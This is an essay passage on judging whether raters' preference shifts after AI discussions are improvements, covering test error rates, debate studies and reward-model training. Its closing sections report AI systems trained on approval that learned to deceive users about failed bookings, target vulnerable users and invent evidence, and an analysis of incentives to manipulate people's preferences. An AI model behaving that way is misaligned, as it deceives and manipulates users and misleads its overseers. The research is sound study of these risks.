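The share of shifts that are improvements may also differ between checkable questions and value questions. If only 30 per cent of shifts on value questions are improvements, a shift that passes the test is 63 per cent likely to be an improvement, even with the original error rates. That falls to 36 per cent if the test passes 60 per cent of shifts that are not improvements.

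Testing more checkable questions gives a more precise estimate of *f* only for questions like those about painkillers. With 100 shifts that were not improvements, the developer would know that rate to within about 8 percentage points, and with 10,000, to within 1 point. If *f* on value questions is equally likely to be 20 or 60 per cent, a pass justifies 67 per cent confidence that a shift was an improvement. Testing more value shifts would not average out this uncertainty, because the same unknown rate applies to all of them.

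### The same tests with and without an answer key

Experiments by Bernheim and colleagues, with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions, suggest how much a test can change from one kind of question to another. In their *risky tasks*, people made choices such as $14 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of $30. Sometimes the researchers cut both chances to a fifth of their original size, so the choice was between a 20 per cent chance of $14 and a 10 per cent chance of $30. In the main experiment, most participants were cautious. When one option was certain, they took it about three-quarters of the time, while someone who cared only about average winnings would have taken it half the time. When the researchers cut the chances, participants chose the safer option about 15 percentage points less often, which conflicts with expected utility theory. Economists disagree about whether these patterns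 reflect what people want or mistakes they would correct.

The *risk-free tasks* used the same numbers, but every ticket in a bag paid the same amount. Instead of a 50 per cent chance of $30, a person was offered 0.5 × $30 for certain and had to work out that this was $15. One option was always worth more, so choosing the other was a mistake.

The researchers used these tasks to compare three ways of detecting poor choices. They checked people's understanding by asking them to fill in a table with the chance and prize for each colour of ticket. They asked people to rate their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. They also looked for *matching patterns*, reasoning that if people make the same odd choices in risk-free tasks, where those choices are plainly wrong, the risky choices are probably mistakes too. This last method closely resembles the developer's strategy because both use questions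 with an answer key to judge questions without one.

| Method | Result | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Check understanding | People chose the safe option 75% of the time with a correct table and 67% with an incorrect one | Misunderstanding does not explain caution |
| Ask about confidence | People chose the safe option 43% of the time when their confidence was below 50, and 78% otherwise | Lack of caution is the mistake |
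| Match patterns | People chose the safe option 76% of the time in risky tasks, and its counterpart 64% of the time in risk-free tasks | Caution is the mistake |

The last two methods contradict each other, so the researchers investigated what each was measuring. They asked 600 more people to explain their low confidence by rating eight possible reasons. Four reasons implied that the person might have chosen badly, such as not understanding the options, and four did not, such as having picked an option that might not pay out. In risky tasks, people gave a top rating to a reason of the first kind for only 22 per cent of the choices they explained. For half of the choices, a top-rated reason was that the option was risky. In risk-free tasks, people gave a top rating to a reason of the first kind for 52 per cent of the choices, and confident people were also more often right. A developer who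 validated the confidence question on the risk-free tasks would therefore have approved it, then used it on risky choices, where it mostly measured something other than people's doubts about whether they had chosen well.

The patterns matched largely because some people mistook the checkable, risk-free task for a gamble. In 12 per cent of risk-free tasks, people's tables showed that they thought the payment depended on which ticket came up. When they made this error, they chose the counterpart of the safe option 71 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent when they did not. In a further experiment, some participants saw a prominent reminder that the task involved no risk. They chose the counterpart of the safe option 53 per cent of the time, while caution in the risky tasks remained just as strong. People still chose wrongly in 27 per cent of the risk-free tasks, but their errors hardly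 favoured either option.

In 2024 the economist Ryan Oprea found matching patterns in risky and risk-free tasks, and argued that theories of risk preference designed to explain these choices probably reveal little about what people really value. Critics then found that the patterns in his risk-free tasks came disproportionately from people who had failed comprehension questions. Oprea replied that such people may be inattentive and take shortcuts in every task, and that feedback on the questions had corrected their misunderstandings. In their own data, Bernheim and colleagues found that people who made no comprehension errors were slightly more cautious in the risky tasks, and that errors predicted later confusion despite the feedback. Oprea's data show the opposite for risky tasks, so the dispute is not entirely settled.

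Checking understanding held up better, but its error rates did change, and the same experiments show roughly how much. In risk-free tasks, people had filled in the table correctly for 83 per cent of right choices and 25 per cent of wrong ones, close to the 80 and 20 per cent in the example. Risky tasks have no wrong answers, so the researchers looked at reversals, in which someone gambles when the sure amount is higher but takes the sure amount when it is $2 lower. People passed the check for 82 per cent of pairs of choices without a reversal and 75 per cent of pairs with one. If every reversal were a mistake, and mistakes were as common as sound choices, a choice that passed would be 77 per cent likely to be sound in the risk-free tasks and 52 per cent likely in the risky ones. The real fall is probably smaller, because some people who reverse their choice are nearly indifferent between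 the options.

People also seem to approach the two kinds of task differently. In one experiment, 82 per cent said they had done calculations in the risk-free tasks, compared with 48 per cent in the risky ones. Raters' approaches may differ just as much if they look for a fact when they choose a dose but imagine a hospital bed when they choose for the father.

### Accuracy and agreement after a second look

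Without an answer key, researchers can still measure whether people agree more after a procedure. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) measured both agreement and accuracy by asking 643 people to estimate the prices of 30 New York apartments and then review their estimates in one of five ways. They scored accuracy by how close an estimate came to the listing price, and agreement by how close it came to the average estimate.

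| Review | Estimates changed | Gain in accuracy | Gain in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One apartment at a time | 29% | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| One at a time, with a computer model's estimate | 67% | $105,000 | $122,000 |
| Random pairs of apartments | 29% | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Pairs that most people would rank the other way round | 39% | $33,000 | $26,000 |
| The same pairs, with the majority's ranking shown | 43% | $28,000 | $26,000 |

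When people simply reconsidered their estimates, they changed more than a quarter of them, but the estimates did not become clearly more accurate or more alike. Reviewing pairs of apartments where their estimates conflicted with the majority view improved both accuracy and agreement, because the majority was usually right. The program that chose the pairs was trained only on people's opinions about which apartment cost more, yet it ranked 88.5 per cent of pairs correctly by their real prices. On a question of value, the same procedure could produce as much agreement around a majority view that nobody can check. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues accept that on subjective tasks researchers can claim only that judgments became more consistent.

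Telling people that they disagreed with the majority had no detectable effect on either gain. The researchers consider this useful where openly steering people would be wrong. But choosing which answers people review also steers them, and an AI system could use that choice alone to move raters toward the majority's view of comfort care.

### Debates without a right answer

Debate between AI systems has improved human judges' accuracy on factual claims, which makes it a natural candidate for questions of value. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried it on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They asked four language models for their views on 300 questions, repeating each question five times and then rewording it, and kept the 145 on which no model's view changed with the rewording. The models then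 debated one another, each arguing both sides, and a weaker model chose the winner.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the view they already held. The researchers take this as support for the idea behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. However, the judge may have shared the debaters' views. When both debaters wrote their arguments at the same time, the judge assessed each question 24 times, with different debaters and orders, and on average picked the same answer about 85 per cent of the time. Some answers may also be easier to defend, whoever argues for them. Asking for the judge's opinion before each debate, and separately analysing questions on which the debaters hold different views, would help distinguish these explanations.

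The researchers also had another model compare arguments that each debater had written for and against its own view. It generally rated the arguments against the debater's view as clearer and more relevant, so the more persuasive arguments were not the ones rated higher for quality. On a factual question, an answer key could show whether persuasiveness or rated quality correlated with the truth, but these questions had no answer key.

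Two further results reflected how the debates were set up rather than the merits of the arguments. When one debater could see the other's latest argument before replying, the judge favoured whoever spoke second. When the researchers described a judge whose opinions conflicted with a model's own, the model often chose to argue for the judge's side. No people judged these debates, so the results can't show how human raters would respond.

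Even if debate favours sincere debaters, the effect differs between the two kinds of question. A model that knows more medicine than the rater will often be right about a dose, so being more persuasive when it is sincere pulls the rater toward the truth. Its view about the father comes from its training, and a debate that favours that view would pass it on to raters whether or not they had good reason to accept it.

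### Whether good results carry over

Results on checkable questions may transfer to questions about values because raters bring the same attention, vanity and tiredness to both. A contradiction or a false premise also weakens an argument about comfort care as much as one about a drug dose, so a procedure that helps people notice such faults should be useful for both kinds of question.

If a flattering AI system can persuade raters to choose the wrong dose as easily as the right one, a developer has little reason to trust what they say about the father after talking to the same system. But a procedure that fails on checkable questions may still help with questions about values. Asking raters to picture the father's last weeks, for example, might help them judge his case without teaching them anything about painkillers.

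Many value judgments are also uncontroversial. Nearly everyone who asks an AI system to design a fusion generator would want one that is hard to turn into a bomb, though few would think to say so. For such judgments, near-universal agreement among people who understand the design could serve as an answer key. This would not help in the father's case, because well-informed people disagree about it.

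One argument against transfer is that results already vary among tasks that researchers can score. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses on decision tasks and gains on tasks that involved creating content. If the effect can reverse between two kinds of task that researchers can score, a good score on one kind is weak evidence about a third kind that nobody can score.

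Another problem with sandwiching is that someone has to act as the expert. Suppose most raters favour treatment and most members of an ethics panel favour comfort care. A procedure that moved the raters toward the panel would score well, but it might only have replaced the raters' values with the panel's. If the panel members went through the same procedure and concluded that doctors should stop treating patients who want to continue, the developer would probably blame the procedure, and would then be judging it by moral views they already held.

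Some philosophers raise the more basic objection that there are no moral facts. A painkiller's effects don't depend on what anyone thinks, and they help explain why careful people settle on the same dose. If nothing plays that role for the worth of an extra month of life, then there is no right answer about the month, and a procedure's success with doses is no evidence that it can find one. Bernheim and colleagues doubt only that evidence could ever prove a fully informed person's objectives wrong.

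Even if moral facts exist, it isn't safe to assume that a procedure that works on checkable questions will also work on values. Developers have no answer key for moral questions, so they can't measure how often a test gets them wrong. Checkable questions are still useful if there are no moral facts. A rater can choose badly by her own standards, for instance because she misjudges what treatment will do or forgets something she cares about, and checkable questions can show whether a procedure reduces such errors. They offer much less guidance about a rater who sees the situation clearly and comes to care about different things.

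### Questions in between

A developer can rely less on extrapolation by testing the procedure on checkable questions that share some features with questions of value.

Nobody, including the AI system, can supply the answer to a forecasting question while raters are discussing it. For example, raters could estimate the chance that each of 100 patients in the father's condition will leave hospital within two months. After the two months, the developer would score each forecast by its squared error, (p − o)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the patient left and 0 if not. A rater who moved from 50 to 70 per cent would reduce her error from 0.25 to 0.09 if the patient left, and increase it to 0.49 if not.

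*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) cites work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock on *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records who combine structured methods with regular calibration. They outperform both experts without such methods and purely statistical approaches. But calibration means comparing forecasts with what happened, and a rater judging how much the extra month was worth will have no outcome to compare that judgment with. To see how much feedback matters, a developer could withhold all outcomes from half of the forecasters until the end.

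Old disputes are closer to questions of value in another way, because people had loyalties and experts disagreed. For example, raters could consider whether everyone should have regular chest X-rays, reading only what was known before experts settled the question. The developer would then check whether the procedure moves the raters toward the eventual answer. However, an AI system's training data may already include that answer. Settled disputes may also be the ones with unusually clear evidence, which would make the test look more reliable than it is.

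Some value questions depend on a fact, and for these a rater can say beforehand how the fact would decide her answer. Before the discussion, she might write that she would choose treatment if the father's chance of recovery were above 10 per cent, and comfort care if it were lower. If the true figure is 2 per cent, her rule implies comfort care. The developer can count how often the procedure leads raters to the choices their rules imply. If the discussion persuades her to change the rule itself, the developer again has no correct answer to check her choice against.

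Results from several of these steps are more useful together than any one alone. Suppose a test passes 80 per cent of improvements at every step, but the share of other shifts it passes rises from 20 per cent on drug doses to 30 per cent on forecasts and 45 per cent on old disputes. If improvements and other shifts are equally likely beforehand, the chance that a shift that passes is an improvement falls from 80 per cent to 73 and then 64. The developer should then expect a figure below 64 per cent on the question about the father. If the share stayed near 20 per cent at every step, a figure close to 80 would be easier to defend. The developer would still have to judge how closely an old argument about X-rays resembles a decision about a dying man.

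## Using the tests on preference data for training AI

When a developer trains a system on raters' second answers, a wrong guess about why the raters changed their minds affects everyone who later uses the system. One test rarely gives enough confidence to train on these answers, so the developer has to combine several tests and decide what to do with answers that remain in doubt. The training may also reward the system for changing people's preferences.

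### Combining tests

Suppose again that a test passes 80 per cent of improvements and 20 per cent of other shifts. A pass favours improvement by 4 to 1, so a developer who began at even odds is now 80 per cent confident. If a second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, passing both gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. In general,

odds after both = π/(1 − π) × s<sub>1</sub>/f<sub>1</sub> × s<sub>2</sub>/f<sub>2</sub>.

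As before, π is the share of shifts that are improvements, *s* is the share of improvements that pass a test, and *f* is the share of other shifts that pass it. The rates for the second test apply only to shifts that have passed the first.

If the same influence gets past both tests, f<sub>2</sub> will be well above 20 per cent. If f<sub>2</sub> is 50 per cent, the odds after both tests are 6.4 to 1, a probability of 86 per cent. If the second test always gives the same result as the first, confidence stays at 80 per cent, and adding more such tests doesn't raise it.

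The tests of persistence and endorsement are likely to miss the same cases of skilled persuasion. A rater who heard a memorable and flattering case for comfort care may still prefer it a month later and be glad she had the conversation. The tests of learning and resistance to counter-arguments can both miss the effect of a one-sided briefing, because rebutting the other side's objections raises quiz scores and also prepares raters to dismiss those objections.

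Pairing tests works better when they have different weaknesses. A follow-up after a month mainly detects changes caused by tiredness or a passing mood. Telling the AI system to argue the opposite side mainly detects persuasion that works equally well in either direction. A skilled persuader could easily pass the first test and fail the second.

A developer can estimate the overlap using questions with an answer key. Among raters who moved to a wrong answer and passed one test, the developer counts how many also pass the other. With 50 such raters, the margin of error is up to 14 percentage points. Using the estimate for value questions still relies on the transfer assumption.

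### One study for several tests

A single study could collect most of the necessary data. All raters first answer the end-of-life question and several factual ones. The study then randomly assigns them to three equal groups. One group talks with an AI system that argues for reply A, another talks with one that argues for reply B, and the third has no conversation. In the conversations, the system also argues for either the right or the wrong answer to each factual question, chosen at random. All three groups answer the questions again after the same interval. Just before they do, some raters in each group read that the developer expects A, some read that it expects B, and the others read neither. Everyone answers once more after a month.

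Suppose that, among raters who read no statement, support for B rises by 1 percentage point in the control group, rises by 16 when the system argues for B, and falls by 4 when it argues for A. Relative to the control group, the conversations moved support for B by +15 and −5 points. If the effects simply add together, then

shift toward B either way = (15 − 5)/2 = 5 points,

shift that follows the instruction = (15 + 5)/2 = 10 points.

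The developer could have reversed the 10 points by changing one instruction, so those points are a poor basis for a training label. The other 5 may reflect better reasons for B, but they may also have come from tired raters picking the shorter reply, or from the system producing more convincing arguments for a view it already tends to express.

| Part of the study | What it identifies | Main cost |
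|---|---|---|
| Answering again | Noise, regression to the mean and practice | A third of the raters provide no reflective answers |
| Arguments for A or B at random | How much of the shift follows the system's instructions | Half the conversations may push people toward the worse reply |
| Statements that the developer expects A or B | Bounds on experimenter demand | Three times as many raters, if all groups are the same size |
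| Factual questions | Correction and misleading rates, and the tests' error rates | Longer sessions, and false beliefs to correct afterwards |
| Follow-up after a month | Retention | Delay, repeat payments and dropouts |

With 200 raters per group, the 5-point estimate would have a margin of error of about 8 points. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,500 raters per group, or 4,500 in all. Adding equally large groups for the statements about what the developer expects would bring the total to 13,500. Most developers would probably accept smaller groups for those statements, and therefore wider bounds.

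Correcting harmful false beliefs also conflicts with measuring how long they last. The developer can't let raters believe for a month that a dangerous dose of a painkiller is safe. It would have to correct such beliefs immediately and measure retention on harmless questions, such as which of two rivers is longer. But false beliefs about rivers may last longer or fade faster than false beliefs about medicine.

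### A working system that asks people to reflect

The reward model built by Blair and colleagues already uses reflective answers. A person first names a value, such as respect. The system sorts examples of an agent's behaviour into groups of similar ones and shows her a typical example from each. She discusses these with a language model, GPT-3.5, which also suggests features for her to consider, and she can go through them again if her idea of respect has changed. The system then asks about the example it is least sure of, which is the one with the highest

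U = 1 − |p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>|,

where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>0</sub> are the probabilities the model assigns to "respectful" and "disrespectful". An example at 55 and 45 per cent scores 0.9, and one at 95 and 5 per cent scores 0.1. Finally, the model uses the whole conversation to label new examples.

In the first study, 21 participants judged whether an agent picking apples on a small grid behaved respectfully toward three others. In the second, nine participants chose whom a self-driving car should spare.

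| Model | Apple picking | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| With reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Same examples, no reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |

The apple-picking figures give equal weight to accuracy on respectful and disrespectful examples, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The dialogue needed only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second, while the neural network used 30. The reflective system compared best with ordinary training when there were few examples and people disagreed widely about what the value meant, and ordinary training did better with more examples and more agreement.

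The study applied few of the tests. Participants could say whether their understanding had settled, which is a limited form of endorsement, and interviewers asked them how their labelling had changed. But Blair and colleagues collected no labels before the dialogue, had no comparison group that answered twice without the dialogue, and did not follow up. They link the system's suggestions to revised definitions of respect in five participants and regard these revisions as refinement, though they could equally be the result of persuasion.

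Some of the missing data would have taken little time to collect. Labelling 50 examples took about 14 minutes, so labels from before the dialogue would have added about five hours across all 21 participants. Randomising the model's suggestions would have taken no extra time. If participants cared about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard mainly when the model had mentioned it, the suggestion must have influenced them. The researchers would still have to find out whether the suggestion reminded participants of something they already cared about or gave them a new idea.

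### When a shift stays ambiguous

Even a good study will leave some shifts unexplained. The developer can keep both answers, weight them, ask again or leave the item out. Many reward models estimate the probability that a person prefers B from the difference between the two replies' scores:

P(B) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>B</sub> − r<sub>A</sub>)</sup>).

Suppose the developer gives weight *w* to the second answer of a rater who moved from A to B, and 1 − *w* to her first. A model trained on that rater alone would fit best when P(B) = *w*, so equal weights would train it to rate the replies as equally good. Across the 200 raters, how the developer treats the 50 who switched determines which reply wins.

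| Treatment of the 50 raters who switched | Support for B |
|---|---|
| Use their first answers | 40% |
| Leave them out | 46.7% |
| Keep both answers with equal weight | 47.5% |
| Give the second answer 80% of the weight | 52% |
| Use their second answers | 55% |

B leads only if the second answers get more than two-thirds of the weight.

Keeping both answers lets the developer reconsider later, when it may have better evidence. But a reward model trained on both can't distinguish one rater who is torn from two raters who firmly disagree, so the developer should also store the answers separately. Weighting the answers makes use of the test results, but the weights are only as reliable as the error rates used to set them.

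Asking a rater again helps most when noise is the likely cause of a changed answer. If she departs from her usual answer 10 per cent of the time, the majority of three answers will differ from it only 2.8 per cent of the time. But if an AI system persuaded her to give an answer, she will probably repeat it. The extra question may also influence her. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak.

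Leaving an item out is reasonable when the developer needs clear answers, for example to test a model. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of AI responses after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Their answers were inconsistent when they had first called one response only slightly better, so the researchers tested models only on pairs where people had called one response much better.

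Leaving items out of training data can remove the questions on which the system most needs guidance. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that curating preference data for its reward models repeatedly turned up pairs that even trained annotators could not confidently judge. Leaving out inconsistent people can also bias the results. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency was skewed in one direction, so removing the least consistent raters shifted average ratings by 13.2 points and reversed many majority verdicts.

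A bad decision may not show up in the finished reward model. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences, and training reward models on unstable labels did not visibly change standard measures of quality.

The developer therefore has to decide in advance which error would be worse. Let C<sub>1</sub> be the cost of wrongly discarding a first answer and C<sub>2</sub> the cost of wrongly keeping it. If *P* is the probability that the second answer is better, using it risks (1 − P)C<sub>1</sub> and keeping the first risks PC<sub>2</sub>. The developer should use the second answer when

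P > C<sub>1</sub>/(C<sub>1</sub> + C<sub>2</sub>).

If wrongly discarding a first answer is three times as costly, the developer should be more than 75 per cent confident before doing so.

There is a case for setting C<sub>1</sub> that high, because a rater can't go back and answer as someone who has never heard the system's arguments. If the system talked her out of a sound view, discarding her first answer removes that view from the data and trains the next version on what the previous one persuaded her to say. Keeping a mistaken first answer, such as one based on a false survival figure, also does harm, but the developer can correct the figure and ask her again.

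### Rewards for changing people

Training on later preferences can also give a system an incentive to change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analysed this problem by extending a Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system takes actions, moves between states of the world and collects rewards. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* is

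M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R<sub>θ</sub>⟩.

S is the set of states of the world, and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of the person's possible *cognitive states*, which include preferences, beliefs and emotions. T gives the probabilities of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state after each action. R<sub>θ</sub> is the reward that the person in cognitive state θ would assign to an action. The same action can therefore have different rewards, and the developer has to choose which ones count.

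In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob's preferences at each step determine the system's reward for that step. Over *H* steps, always showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100(*H* − 1), while doing nothing earns 10*H*. Doing nothing is better over two steps (20 against 0), but showing him conspiracy theories is better over three (100 against 30). Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for permanent changes in preferences. If the average reward after the change can be higher than any average available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always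 get more reward by making the change.

They compare eight objectives that a developer might choose.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What the system does with Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | Converts him, if there are at least three steps |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Converts him, even with only one step |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he began as one |
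| Natural shifts reward | Bob's as it would have developed without the system | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each step, with no change to how his views would naturally develop | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, for one step only | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he is one |
| Privileged reward | That of whichever version of Bob the developer considers right | Depends on the version |
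| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob's | Leaves him alone |

The last objective allows a policy π only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(π<sub>noop</sub>) for every θ.

EU<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total reward as judged in cognitive state θ, and π<sub>noop</sub> is the policy of doing nothing. The system picks a policy that meets this condition and that it cannot improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. For the raters, this would mean accepting a discussion only if both their earlier and later selves preferred it to no discussion.

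Caution can also rule out helpful influence. In a second example with exactly the same numbers, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She objects to the nudges while she is tired but is glad of them once she has energy. Because the numbers are the same, an objective will lead the AI either to convert Bob and get Diana exercising, or to do neither. Someone therefore has to use information beyond the numbers to judge which influence is an improvement.

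A developer can't avoid the problem by using people's first answers either. In another example, Derek wants to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that follows his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has come to hate it.

Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF most resembles final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading it, so a system can gain by flattering them or hiding information. Long discussions with the system before the second answer would give it more chances to do this. A developer could reduce the incentive by using a separate system for the discussions and never rewarding it for the raters' answers. But if that system is an earlier version of the one in training, the raters may still pass its views on to its successor.

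These examples are simple and assume that the developer knows how each version of a person would judge every action. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the incentive by training language models on approval from simulated users. One chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Another, in therapy-like conversations, learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who wanted encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to identify them and behaved properly with the rest, so a test that averages over all raters could easily miss the manipulation. Filtering out bad conversations with another language model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The study does not show how common vulnerable users are, because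 the researchers designed them to reward harmful replies.

### Persuasion under limits

A developer that rewards persuasion can also penalise unacceptable methods. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tried this with 1,221 criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. A language model acting as prosecutor had three turns to persuade another, acting as juror, to convict. Because each case had a fixed list of evidence, the researchers could identify claims the prosecutor had invented.

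Training two small models with a reward based on how far they moved the juror's belief made them much more persuasive. Against a juror who started with a 10 per cent belief in conviction, their average effects rose from 49 and 37 percentage points to 86. But invented claims also rose, from about one per trial to more than six, and misrepresentation and coercive language increased. Logical arguments were associated with larger shifts in belief too, but the reward did not favour them over dishonest methods.

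Wei and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for each unacceptable tactic *k*:

reward = μ<sub>3</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub> + 0.1r<sub>f</sub> − 0.3 × Σx<sub>k</sub>.

The juror's belief in conviction is μ<sub>0</sub> at the start and μ<sub>3</sub> after three turns. The term r<sub>f</sub> rewards correct formatting, and x<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the prosecutor used tactic *k* and 0 otherwise. The penalty cut the number of unacceptable tactics by a little over half, but the models' persuasiveness grew by only about 26 per cent. When the models first learned from honest examples by a stronger model, unacceptable tactics fell by 72 and 61 per cent, and persuasiveness grew by 31 and 49 per cent.

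Other remedies worked less well. Instructions and honest examples reduced unacceptable tactics at first, but the models returned to those tactics when the reward still depended only on belief. Training the models to recognise invented claims made them almost perfect at it, but they used about as many unacceptable tactics as before.

The penalty mostly reduced coercion, and distortion of the evidence was harder to remove. The same language model identified bad tactics both during training and in the final evaluation, so the prosecutor may have improved partly by avoiding what that model could detect. The prosecutor was also rewarded for moving the juror toward conviction whether or not the defendant was guilty. A developer who used this method to move raters toward comfort care might get more honest arguments, but the raters' agreement would not show that comfort care was the better choice.
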